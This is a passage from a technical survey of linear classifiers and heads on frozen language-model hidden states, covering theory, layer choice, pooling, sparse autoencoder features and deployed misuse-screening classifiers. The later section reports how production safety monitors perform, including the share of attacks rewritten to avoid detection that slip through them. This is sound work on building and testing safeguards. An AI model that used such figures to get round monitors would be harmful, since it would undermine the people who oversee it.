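$$-\sum_v P^*(v \mid x)\, u_v \cdot h \;+\; \log \sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sum_v P(v \mid x)\, u_v = \sum_v P^*(v \mid x)\, u_v$. A model with a few thousand dimensions can't match the true probabilities of 100,000 tokens one by one, but at the optimum it gets this average exactly right.

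The same bound then holds for linear classifiers on $\bar{u}$, with one restriction. A classifier with weights $\lambda$ gives token $v$ the weight $\lambda \cdot u_v$, so tokens with similar unembedding vectors must have similar weights. This doesn't prevent the classifier from separating "good" from "bad", but it rules out tasks that depend on a fine distinction between near-synonyms.

The last step is from $\bar{u}$ to $h$. The slope of $\log \sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}$ with respect to $h$ is $\bar{u}$. If this logarithm were a quadratic function of $h$, which is roughly the case when the unembedding vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, its slope would be linear:

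$$\bar{u}(x) = A h + b$$

Every linear classifier on $\bar{u}$ would then also be a linear classifier on $h$, so the bound would cover the features that people use in practice.

In GPT-2 the quadratic fits the logarithm very well, but the linear relation holds only weakly. The best linear fit left 18% of the squared length of $\bar{u}$ unexplained on IMDb reviews, 28% on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and 39% on AG News. Both can be true because one curve can closely match another's values and still have a different slope.

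### Testing the theory on GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues tested these ideas on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They trained linear classifiers on several kinds of fixed features from the end of each text, and fine-tuned the model for comparison. The prompts were "This movie is" for SST and "This article is about" for AG News. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Hidden state $h$ | Average vector $\bar{u}$ | Up to 30 word probabilities | Class words only | Random projection | Fine-tuning |
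|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 2 classes | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 91.4 |
| SST with prompt | 89.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 92.3 |
| SST, 5 classes | 49.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 23.1 | 50.2 |
| SST, 5 classes, with prompt | 49.4 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 53.5 |
| AG News | 90.7 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 94.5 |
| AG News with prompt | 91.1 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 94.4 |

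The column for up to 30 word probabilities is the most direct test of sentence completion. The researchers picked 14 words for each dataset, such as "charming", "flawed" and ":(" for SST, and used each word's probability with and without a space in front. On SST with no prompt, a classifier using only these probabilities scored 82.6%, about five points below one using all 768 entries of $h$. Much of what a linear classifier uses in $h$ therefore concerns which sentiment words might come next.

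As a control, the random projection compresses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary into 768 random mixtures, the same number of features as $h$. It reaches only 67.5%, so the choice of words evidently matters. However, the control is weaker than it looks, because a few very likely words such as "The" dominate any random mixture of probabilities, much as they did in the plain-probability version of MULI, the detector of harmful prompts.

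Adding a prompt improved every kind of fixed feature on SST, and the gains mostly fit the role of $B$. A prompt moves probability towards informative words, so features built from probabilities should gain more than $h$. On two-class SST, the gain was 8.9 points for the random projection, 4.0 for $\bar{u}$ and 2.8 for the chosen words, compared with 1.9 for $h$. The exception was the pair of class words, ":)" and ":(", which gained only 0.4 points.

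Some evidence also supports the role of $\gamma$. The "sentiment neuron" network, trained only on product reviews, reached 91.8% on SST with fixed features, but it differs from GPT-2 in more than its training text. Saunshi and colleagues provided a closer comparison by training a model with GPT-2's architecture on Amazon reviews. It reached 89.4% without a prompt, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary GPT-2.

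They also tested the square-root relationship by measuring the model's prediction loss and the classification loss of $\bar{u}$ on SST at many points during training. A square-root curve fitted the results reasonably well, but this is weak evidence, because the curve had three adjustable constants and an upper bound doesn't imply that the losses will follow its shape.

The theory doesn't explain why $h$ does better than $\bar{u}$. In the table, $h$ beats $\bar{u}$ on every task, by as much as six points, and on a ten-topic dataset of Yahoo questions $h$ scored 69.2% and $\bar{u}$ 56.7%. If the linear relation held and $A$ were invertible, the two would do equally well. The hidden state therefore contains useful information, in linear form, that the theorem doesn't cover.

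Saunshi and colleagues designed a training objective, Quad, for which the theory works without the quadratic assumption, because the best hidden state is exactly a linear function of the true probabilities. But Quad produced worse features than the ordinary objective, reaching 79.2% on SST compared with 89.4% when both were trained on Amazon reviews. Adding a prompt raised Quad's result to 84.3%.

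The strong form has the same problem here as on Yelp. Classifiers trained on counts of word sequences did better than those trained on GPT-2's hidden states on AG News (92.4% to 90.7%), DBPedia (98.6% to 97.2%) and IMDb (89.8% to 88.1%). The hidden states did clearly better on smaller datasets such as SST, where the counts reached 80.9%.

### Text from a hidden Markov model

Saunshi and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of the next-word probabilities. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derive this from a model of how text comes about. They suppose that a hidden Markov model writes it. At each step the writer is in one of several latent states, moves to another at random, and emits a word with probabilities that depend only on the current state. (The usual name is "hidden states", but these have nothing to do with the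 vectors inside a language model.)

The task is to recover something about the latent state, such as whether the writer is pleased. More precisely, the label depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of the latent states, given the text. The emission matrix $W$ has one column for each latent state, which lists the probabilities of all words in that state. If $q$ is the vector of latent-state probabilities at some position, given the rest of the text, then the word probabilities there are

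$$p = W q$$

When the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, $W$ has a left inverse $W^\dagger$, and the latent state probabilities $q = W^\dagger p$ are a linear function of the word probabilities $p$. The label is a linear function of $q$, so a single linear head can compute it from $p$.

For example, take a vocabulary of "good", "bad" and "film" and two latent states:

| Word | Praise | Complaint | Sarcasm |
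|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

We ignore the sarcasm column for now. If praise has probability $q$, then "good" has probability $0.1 + 0.4q$ and "bad" has probability $0.5 - 0.4q$. Their difference is $0.8q - 0.4$, so praise is the more likely state exactly when "good" is more likely than "bad".

If we add a third class, sarcasm, whose column of word probabilities is the average of the columns for praise and complaint, then a text that is equally likely to be praise or complaint produces the same word probabilities (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) as a text that is certainly sarcastic. No classifier, linear or non-linear, can tell the two texts apart from these probabilities alone.

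This always happens when there are more latent states than words, because columns can't be linearly independent if there are more of them than there are entries in each column. Wei and colleagues expect real text to have more latent states than words, since hidden Markov models with more latent states predict language better.

The result also holds for the last hidden state $h$ if the model predicts perfectly and its unembedding vectors are varied enough. Two texts with the same next-word probabilities then have the same $h$. If a sarcastic text and a sincere one had the same probabilities, a classifier could not tell them apart using the last layer at that position. This limit does not apply to earlier layers or other positions.

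### How a trained prompt helps

Wei and colleagues show that a soft prompt, the trained input vectors described earlier, can avoid the problem for some tasks. In their analysis, the prompt behaves like an invented word that is likely in some latent states and impossible in others. Placing it before the text multiplies the probability of each latent state by a factor learned in training, which can be zero. If the prompt removes every state irrelevant to the task, only the columns of the remaining states have to be independent.

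In the example above, a head alone cannot decide whether sarcasm is more likely than praise. A prompt that rules out complaint makes this possible, because it leaves only the columns for praise and sarcasm, which are linearly independent. When these two states are equally likely, "bad" is half as probable as "good", so the classifier answers "sarcasm" when the probability of "bad" is more than half that of "good". The full theorem adds a condition on the transitions between states, because the prompt acts one step earlier and can only keep a set of states that some earlier states lead to.

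Wei and colleagues trained BERT-like models on synthetic text with ten words and between 4 and 30 latent states. A soft prompt with a linear head outperformed a linear head alone at every number of states, especially when there were more states than words. These models had learned their probabilities from data, so the soft prompt's advantage doesn't depend on perfect prediction.

A second version of the theory adds a memory that stays fixed throughout the text. For a sentence about a cow in a pasture, one memory cell might hold the subject, another the place and a third the sentiment. Grammar changes from word to word, and some positions reveal more about the memory than others. A noun can indicate the place, for example, but "the" hardly can. A head with an attention step can select the informative positions, so the independence condition need only hold there. In simulations, this kind of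 head reached nearly 100% accuracy on text generated with a memory, well above a linear head on ordinary hidden Markov text, but the two setups differed in both the head and the data.

All these theorems concern masked models and classification heads that take output probabilities as input. Most current models predict from left to right, and the heads that developers use take $h$ directly as input.

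### Newer theories of the hidden state

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, aim at $h$ itself. They suppose that discrete concepts, such as topic or language, generate both the text so far and the next word. Their claim is that training makes the hidden state roughly a linear function of the *logarithms* of the concepts' probabilities:

$$h \approx A \left[\log P(c \mid x)\right]_c + b$$

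where $c$ runs over all combinations of concepts. Logarithms enter through the label-word identity, which makes $(u_i - u_0) \cdot h$ the log-ratio of the probabilities of tokens $i$ and $0$. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation, and with enough sufficiently different tokens one can solve them for $h$. This at least fits the finding that log-probabilities made far better features for MULI than plain probabilities did.

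The approximation needs two strong conditions. The text and next word together must nearly determine the concepts, and switching between the tokens in these equations must barely change which concepts are likely. Liu and colleagues build $A$ from the differences that these switches make, so the second condition shrinks the entries of $A$ as well as the error. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the part of $h$ that tracks concepts is large compared with the error.

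A test of the theory used 27 concepts, each with pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept. It compared the weights of a linear classifier trained for each concept with the average difference between the paired hidden states. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. The alignment within each concept was nearly inevitable, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs. The weaker alignment across concepts is more informative, because it suggests that different concepts have fairly separate directions.

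Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, deals with the problem of classes that correspond to many words. Wang first proves that accurate prediction gives similar unembedding vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, as long as both are frequent. (*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise traces distinctions such as male and female, or noun and verb, to the record of which words follow which contexts.) Now take all the tokens that favour one class, say place names. The evidence for the class is a weighted sum of their probabilities. If their vectors are all close to some average $\bar{u}_k$, then

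$$\log \sum_{v} s_v\, e^{u_v \cdot h} \;\approx\; \bar{u}_k \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

where $s_v$ is how strongly token $v$ favours the class. A sum of exponentials is not linear in $h$, but its logarithm nearly is when the exponents are nearly the same. After "traveled to", many place names are plausible, and they all push $h$ in about the same direction.

Wang's main theorem on classification bounds how much more often a linear head errs than the best possible classifier. The bound combines four quantities:

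- the model's error in predicting tokens;
- the spread of the unembedding vectors within each class's set of words;
- the mismatch between the evidence from likely words and the actual labels;
- the error from fitting the head to $n$ labelled examples, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

More labels improve only the last one, while the other three set a floor on the error that depends on the model and the task. In these terms, the strong form of the feature extraction view is that the floor is low and the head gets near it with few labels.

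Real models again can't meet the theorem's conditions. One condition is that the prediction error must be smaller than the probability of the rarest token, which is at most 0.00002 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model with the error of 0.01 used above. Wang illustrates the geometry with a simulated language of 48 tokens in 16 groups of interchangeable words. The distance between two groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how different their contexts were.

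All these arguments depend on a model that predicts well. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives some reason to expect one. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss over sufficiently large recurrent networks yields text that no test of limited complexity can distinguish from real text over the next $k$ tokens. Their result is about the text the model produces, and its hidden states could still take many forms.

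### Does the architecture force linear structure?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer's design is enough to explain linear features. The parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps. For example, a linear map determines what attention copies from a token, and another produces the next-token scores in the unembedding step. The paper argues that any feature that passes through such a map must lie in the same subspace of the hidden states in every context.

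If a linear map recovers a feature from a text's representation $h$, then $w \cdot h$ gives the feature's value for some fixed vector $w$. The representations of two texts with the same value can therefore differ only at right angles to $w$, so everything relevant to the feature lies along a direction that is the same for every text.

This argument is correct, but it assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Saurez and colleagues apply the theorem to "communicable" features, and they count a feature as communicable only if a linear map can recover it. We don't yet know whether sentiment, sarcasm or anything else a developer cares about is communicable. The architecture guarantees only that the next-token scores are linear in the last hidden state.

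A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its vectors, so tokens can't all have independent directions. If tokens share attributes and only a few attributes matter in any one text, it is efficient to build each token's vector from a smaller set of shared directions, such as a "mammal" direction for both "dog" and "cat". Attributes would then be represented linearly, even when no single token names them. But this argument describes the best solution, which training may not find.

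One experiment uses the model's representation of a class name as the classifier. The hidden vector for "France", minus the average vector for all the country names, provides the weights for recognising phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With no labelled examples, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B classified 83% of phrases correctly among five countries and 84% among six kinds of animal. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of many heads.

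The same method got 38% and 25% with GPT-2 Small. That model has the same linear maps between its parts, so the architecture can't explain the difference. The architecture may limit the form that knowledge takes, but the model still has to learn the knowledge.

### Features that are not linear

Saurez and colleagues also tested a model without a linear output. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of the usual unembedding step. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. Guessing would give 1%, so the probe recovered some of the information about the answer, but most of it was not linearly decodable. In other runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well.

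Linear structure can appear without a linear output, but it is not guaranteed. This matters most for the middle layers of ordinary language models, because the feedforward steps that take them as input are non-linear. Suppose a hidden state encodes two yes-or-no properties along separate directions, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them holds. A feedforward step can compute this label easily, but a linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right. Saurez and colleagues identify another exception in the part of attention that sets how much weight each token gets. It multiplies two hidden states together, so the features it uses need not lie along a single direction.

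## Which hidden states should be read, and how simple can the classifier be?

For short texts and two classes, a good default is to average the hidden states of one layer, a little past the middle of the model, and fit a regularised logistic regression to the average. Long texts and some tasks with more classes need a classifier that can give a few tokens more weight than the rest. Most of the theory above concerns the last layer, but a developer can use any layer, and the last one is rarely the best.

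### The recipe

1. Split the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets, and remove duplicates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, drops test texts that also occur in the training data.
2. Run each text through the frozen model once. For every layer, store either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens, leaving out padding and special markers. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and 3,072 dimensions, so this comes to about 86,000 numbers per text, or 1.7 gigabytes for 10,000 texts at two bytes per number.
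3. Standardise each entry of these vectors by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Compute both on the training texts only, and reuse them for the other sets.
4. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
5. Repeat this for each layer and for several strengths of the penalty, and keep the combination that does best on the validation set.
6. Measure that one classifier on the test set, once.

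With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and standardised vectors $x_i$, the fourth step minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels high probability. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tries five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100.

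When there are fewer training texts than entries in the hidden state, the classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, and its weights would then grow without limit unless training penalises their squares. This penalty is also the reason to standardise the entries. An entry that varies between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same effect, so its penalty is 10,000 times as large.

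Choosing the layer by its test score inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing among 12 layers per model this way, rather than without using test scores, added 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. This increase is small, but some of the differences between layers reported below are no larger.

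*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear classifier with 897 parameters on Qwen 2.5 0.5B separated safe prompts from unsafe ones with an F1 score of 0.95. The paper used no validation set and reported the highest test score over all layers. A bigger problem is that all the unsafe prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so the classifier could have done well by recognising the source.

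Validation data can also lead to a poor choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the detectors, and at those layers both were weak or near chance on most other evaluations. The validation texts therefore need to resemble those the classifier will be used on. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that the best depth differed across eight models, and recommends choosing the layer for each model on a small labelled set and then keeping it fixed.

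### Why earlier layers often do better

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with an average improvement of between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

The usual explanation, given for example by *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025), is that the final layers specialise in predicting the next token. The architecture makes this plausible. Later tokens attend to a token's hidden states in the earlier layers, so training can favour storing information there that helps with later predictions. No token attends to the last layer's output, which is used only to score the next token, so training does not favour keeping any other information there.

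Skean and colleagues add an account based on compression. They take the hidden states of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and divide these by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is low when the states vary in only a few directions. In models that predict from left to right it drops sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model discarding noise while keeping what matters. But entropy doesn't depend on any labels. A low value means that the states vary in few directions, and these need not be the directions a task requires.

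*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that classification scores rose up to the middle layers, dipped, and recovered near the top. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though often not in the very last one, so the middle layers are not always the best to read.

The largest study of the question suggests that depth alone matters little for classification. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 54,000 linear classifiers to nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on 24 classification tasks. Using the hidden states at 60% of the model's depth instead of the last layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, with a mean gain of about half a point over the nine models. These results may differ from those of Skean and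 colleagues partly because clustering and reranking use the vectors as they are, while a trained classifier can reweight a badly scaled vector.

Odonnat and colleagues gained more by reading from a different place within the layer. Just before the feedforward step, a normalisation step divides each token's vector by its overall size and rescales the entries by learned factors. Averages of these normalised vectors, again at 60% depth, beat the last layer's hidden states by 2.0 to 3.5 points on all nine models. This may be because a few tokens with very large vectors dominate an ordinary average, and normalising first prevents this. The figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose this location after seeing the test scores, but using the best location for each model would have added only about 0.4 points more.

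### Pooling over tokens and then layers

A classifier can also use every layer at once. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) first combine the hidden states of all tokens into one summary vector per layer, then combine the summaries into a single vector and feed it to a linear classifier. Both steps use the same operation, which takes $N$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one vector $v$. The paper compares three versions of this operation.

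Direct pooling has nothing to train. It takes either the average or, for each entry, the largest value:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad v_j = \max_i x_{i,j}$$

The scoring gate learns a vector $a$ that determines how much weight each token or layer gets:

$$s_i = \tanh(a \cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Each layer has a gate that weights its tokens, and one more gate weights the layers, which takes about 100,000 parameters in total on Llama-3.2-3B. The gate changes the average fairly little. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, no token can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a prompt of 500 tokens, a single token's share is at most about 1.5%.

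Multi-head self-attention compares the vectors with each other. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the $x_i$. Each attention head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) XW_V$$

where the three $W$ matrices are learned and project the vectors down to $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. A further matrix maps the combined results back to the original size, and pooling reduces them to one vector. Even with the inner dimension cut to a thirty-second of the original, this comes to 35 million parameters.

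The main test was ToxicChat, the dataset of user prompts that Hu and colleagues used to test MULI. The last column below shows the results when the training data came from another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. All figures are F1 scores.

| Aggregator | Parameters on Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.53 | 77.36 | 73.24 | 53.33 |
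| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.49 | 79.23 | 80.94 | 64.81 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.51 | 86.17 | 83.76 | 72.88 |

The ranking is the same on all three models. The two larger ones use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token, so the study doesn't test whether the simpler heads would be enough with a much more powerful model. With training data from WildGuardMix, every head lost at least 11 points. The self-attention head lost the least and scored 72.88, still slightly above the 70.8 of WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model.

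On ToxicChat, the self-attention head also beat ToxicChat-T5, a separate classifier with 780 million parameters that scored 82.2. Its advantage over MULI is less clear. Meyoyan and Del Corro list an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.829 for MULI and 0.898 for their own head on Llama-3.2-3B. But Hu and colleagues reported 0.913 for MULI on Llama 2 7B, so the difference may depend more on the underlying model than on the method.

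Direct pooling is a weak baseline here, because it mixes all the layers, good and bad, in one fixed way. The ToxicChat comparison has no classifier on a single well-chosen layer. The sentiment tests do include one. SentriLlama cuts the same Llama model off at a selected layer and trains a head with between 3,000 and 1.2 million parameters. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | IMDb | SST-2 | Emotion |
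|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 94.07 | 92.29 | 69.18 |
| Scoring gate | 95.05 | 94.42 | 84.58 |
| Self-attention | 95.15 | 95.39 | 87.68 |
| SentriLlama, one layer | 95.79 | 95.94 | 82.20 |

On the two tasks with only positive and negative labels, a much smaller head on one layer did slightly better than a head with 35 million parameters spread over all layers. On Emotion, which has several classes, the larger heads did better, although the gate alone accounts for most of the improvement over direct pooling.

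### When does a head stop being simple?

A self-attention classification head with 35 million parameters is almost a third of the size of the smallest GPT-2. It can make the meaning of one token depend on another, which a linear classifier on averaged hidden states can't do. For example, it can learn from labelled prompts that "kill" is harmless when "process" follows, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" The frozen model has probably computed this already, but we can't tell from a high score whether the head used the model's version or learned its own.

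Meyoyan and Del Corro argue that the improvement comes mainly from where the head reads, and much less from its capacity. Heads of 18 to 283 million parameters all scored between 82.8 and 84.5 on ToxicChat, with no upward trend, so capacity beyond 18 million parameters evidently adds little. However, even the smallest head has about 180 times as many parameters as the scoring gate, and it too can compare tokens. Testing the same head on a randomly initialised model would help separate the effect of where it reads from the effect of its capacity, but the study doesn't report that control.

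The strong form of the feature extraction view therefore needs a limit on what counts as a simple head. A reasonable limit is that the head's score must be a fixed weighted sum of the hidden states. Such a head can add up evidence from different tokens and layers, but the model has to compute any interaction between them. By this standard, the 73.5 on ToxicChat is evidence for the strong form, while the 84.5 supports only the weak form, that fixed features are enough for good accuracy. The scoring gate is a borderline case because its weights depend on the text but can't vary much.

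A limit on the number of parameters would be less useful, because a linear classifier on the combined states of all layers has hundreds of thousands of weights and still can't make one token's meaning depend on another. Linearity isn't a guarantee either, because a linear classifier can learn a lot if it has enough labels, as the word-count classifier did on Yelp.

### Sparse autoencoder features

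Another way to keep the classifier simple is to give it better features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = f(W h + c), \qquad h \approx D z$$

The vector $z$ can have a million entries, but the function $f$ sets nearly all of them to zero for any one text. Many of the nonzero entries correspond to recognisable concepts. If a concept such as "Italian places" has its own entry, a classifier for it should need few labels and no complex combination of weights.

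Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 two-class datasets, mainly with the last token's state at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 entries of $z$ whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods on the raw hidden state, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

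To avoid choosing winners by their test scores, the researchers simulated a developer who always uses whichever method does best on validation data. Adding sparse features to the developer's options did not improve average test results. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have picked sparse features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. There was no average improvement with very small training sets or unbalanced classes either. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels or tested on altered texts, plain logistic regression did better. One sparse feature for the phrase "living room" was almost perfect in English, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing), but reached only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French.

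The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Sparse features from the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary methods were still limited to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let those methods pool tokens using learned attention weights, the share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

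One exception involved CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those sentences, a single sparse feature agreed with the vote far more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. The feature was learned without labels, so it couldn't pick up errors from them. Over the whole test set, though, the two were about equally accurate.

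### Classifiers inside deployed models

Companies that serve chatbots have a practical reason to use hidden states. They need to screen requests for misuse, and a separate classifier has to process every prompt again, which a head on the serving model avoids. (Developers usually call these classifiers probes, although they use them as heads.)

Meyoyan and Del Corro measured how much time each classifier adds when Llama-3.2-3B is the serving model. Processing a ToxicChat prompt and generating one token took 26 milliseconds without a classifier. Direct pooling raised this to 30 milliseconds, the scoring gate to 31 and self-attention to 40. Running Llama Guard 3 first, as a separate model, raised it to 123 milliseconds and increased the memory needed from 6.5 to 22.8 gigabytes.

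In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared such heads with separate classifiers at Anthropic, using Claude 3 models and prompts about biological weapons. A linear head on the average hidden state did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the serving model. The average dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. They therefore applied the same linear head to every token, which gives scores $s_t$ between 0 and 1, and took the highest value of a moving average:

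$$m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t m_t$$

If 20 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.002, but the moving average exceeds 0.96 after five of the 20. With the moving average, the linear head did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% to 9% as much compute as the serving model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer did better, roughly matching a classifier that uses 25% as much. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The linear head therefore missed some usable information, and one extra layer of computation recovered most of it.

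But taking a maximum gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both effects in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their heads use a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the heads below on short prompts only, then tested them on other data that included prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

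| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over all tokens | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

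The design in the fourth row passes each token's state through a small network, computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest. This lets a short dangerous passage dominate its window but usually prevents a single odd token from doing so. Both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have slightly lower errors than this design in the main results, although Kramár and colleagues describe it as better than the prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The design also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, compared with 21% for Flash.

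A cascade uses the head to decide the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. When it passed 8% of prompts to the language model, its error was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. These results informed the heads that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic built a similar system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe. Its head is linear and takes the hidden states of all layers as input. Using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. The head has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but each training label describes a whole conversation, which may become harmful only near the end. The training loss therefore gives token $t$ a weight proportional to

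$$e^{\bar z_t}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the head's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation then has little influence, and a confident false alarm has a great deal. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, this linear head nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also made fairly different errors, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone.

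In the full system, the head screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. Anthropic ran it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The head passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of requests. Screening with the head first cuts the Haiku classifier's computation about 18-fold. Together with a more efficient second-stage model, this reduced the system's computation to about one-fortieth of that used by the single large classifier Anthropic had tested earlier. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the full system adds about 1% to computation. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability.

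## How does a classifier on fixed features compare with fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually beats a plain linear head by a few points on test texts that resemble the training texts. More elaborate heads close most of this gap, and they beat ordinary fine-tuning when there are very few labeled examples. Both methods can do far worse on texts from a new source, where neither is consistently better.

### Moving the boundary or moving the points

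Training a head changes only $w$ and $b$ in $w \cdot h(x) + b$, so each text's hidden state $h(x)$ stays the same, whereas fine-tuning changes $h(x)$.

This matters when no flat boundary separates the classes, as in the earlier case of a label that requires exactly one of two properties. Suppose a review's hidden state has two entries. The first, $p$, is 1 if the review uses words of praise and 0 if it uses words of complaint. The second, $s$, is 1 if the review is sarcastic and 0 otherwise. Sarcasm reverses the meaning, so the review is positive when exactly one entry is 1, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR).

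| Review | True class | $(p, s)$ in the frozen model | $(p, s)$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere complaint | Negative | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sincere praise | Positive | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sarcastic complaint | Positive | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sarcastic praise | Negative | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A linear head gets the positive reviews right only if $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It gets the negative ones right only if $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. No weights and bias satisfy both, however many labels the developer has.

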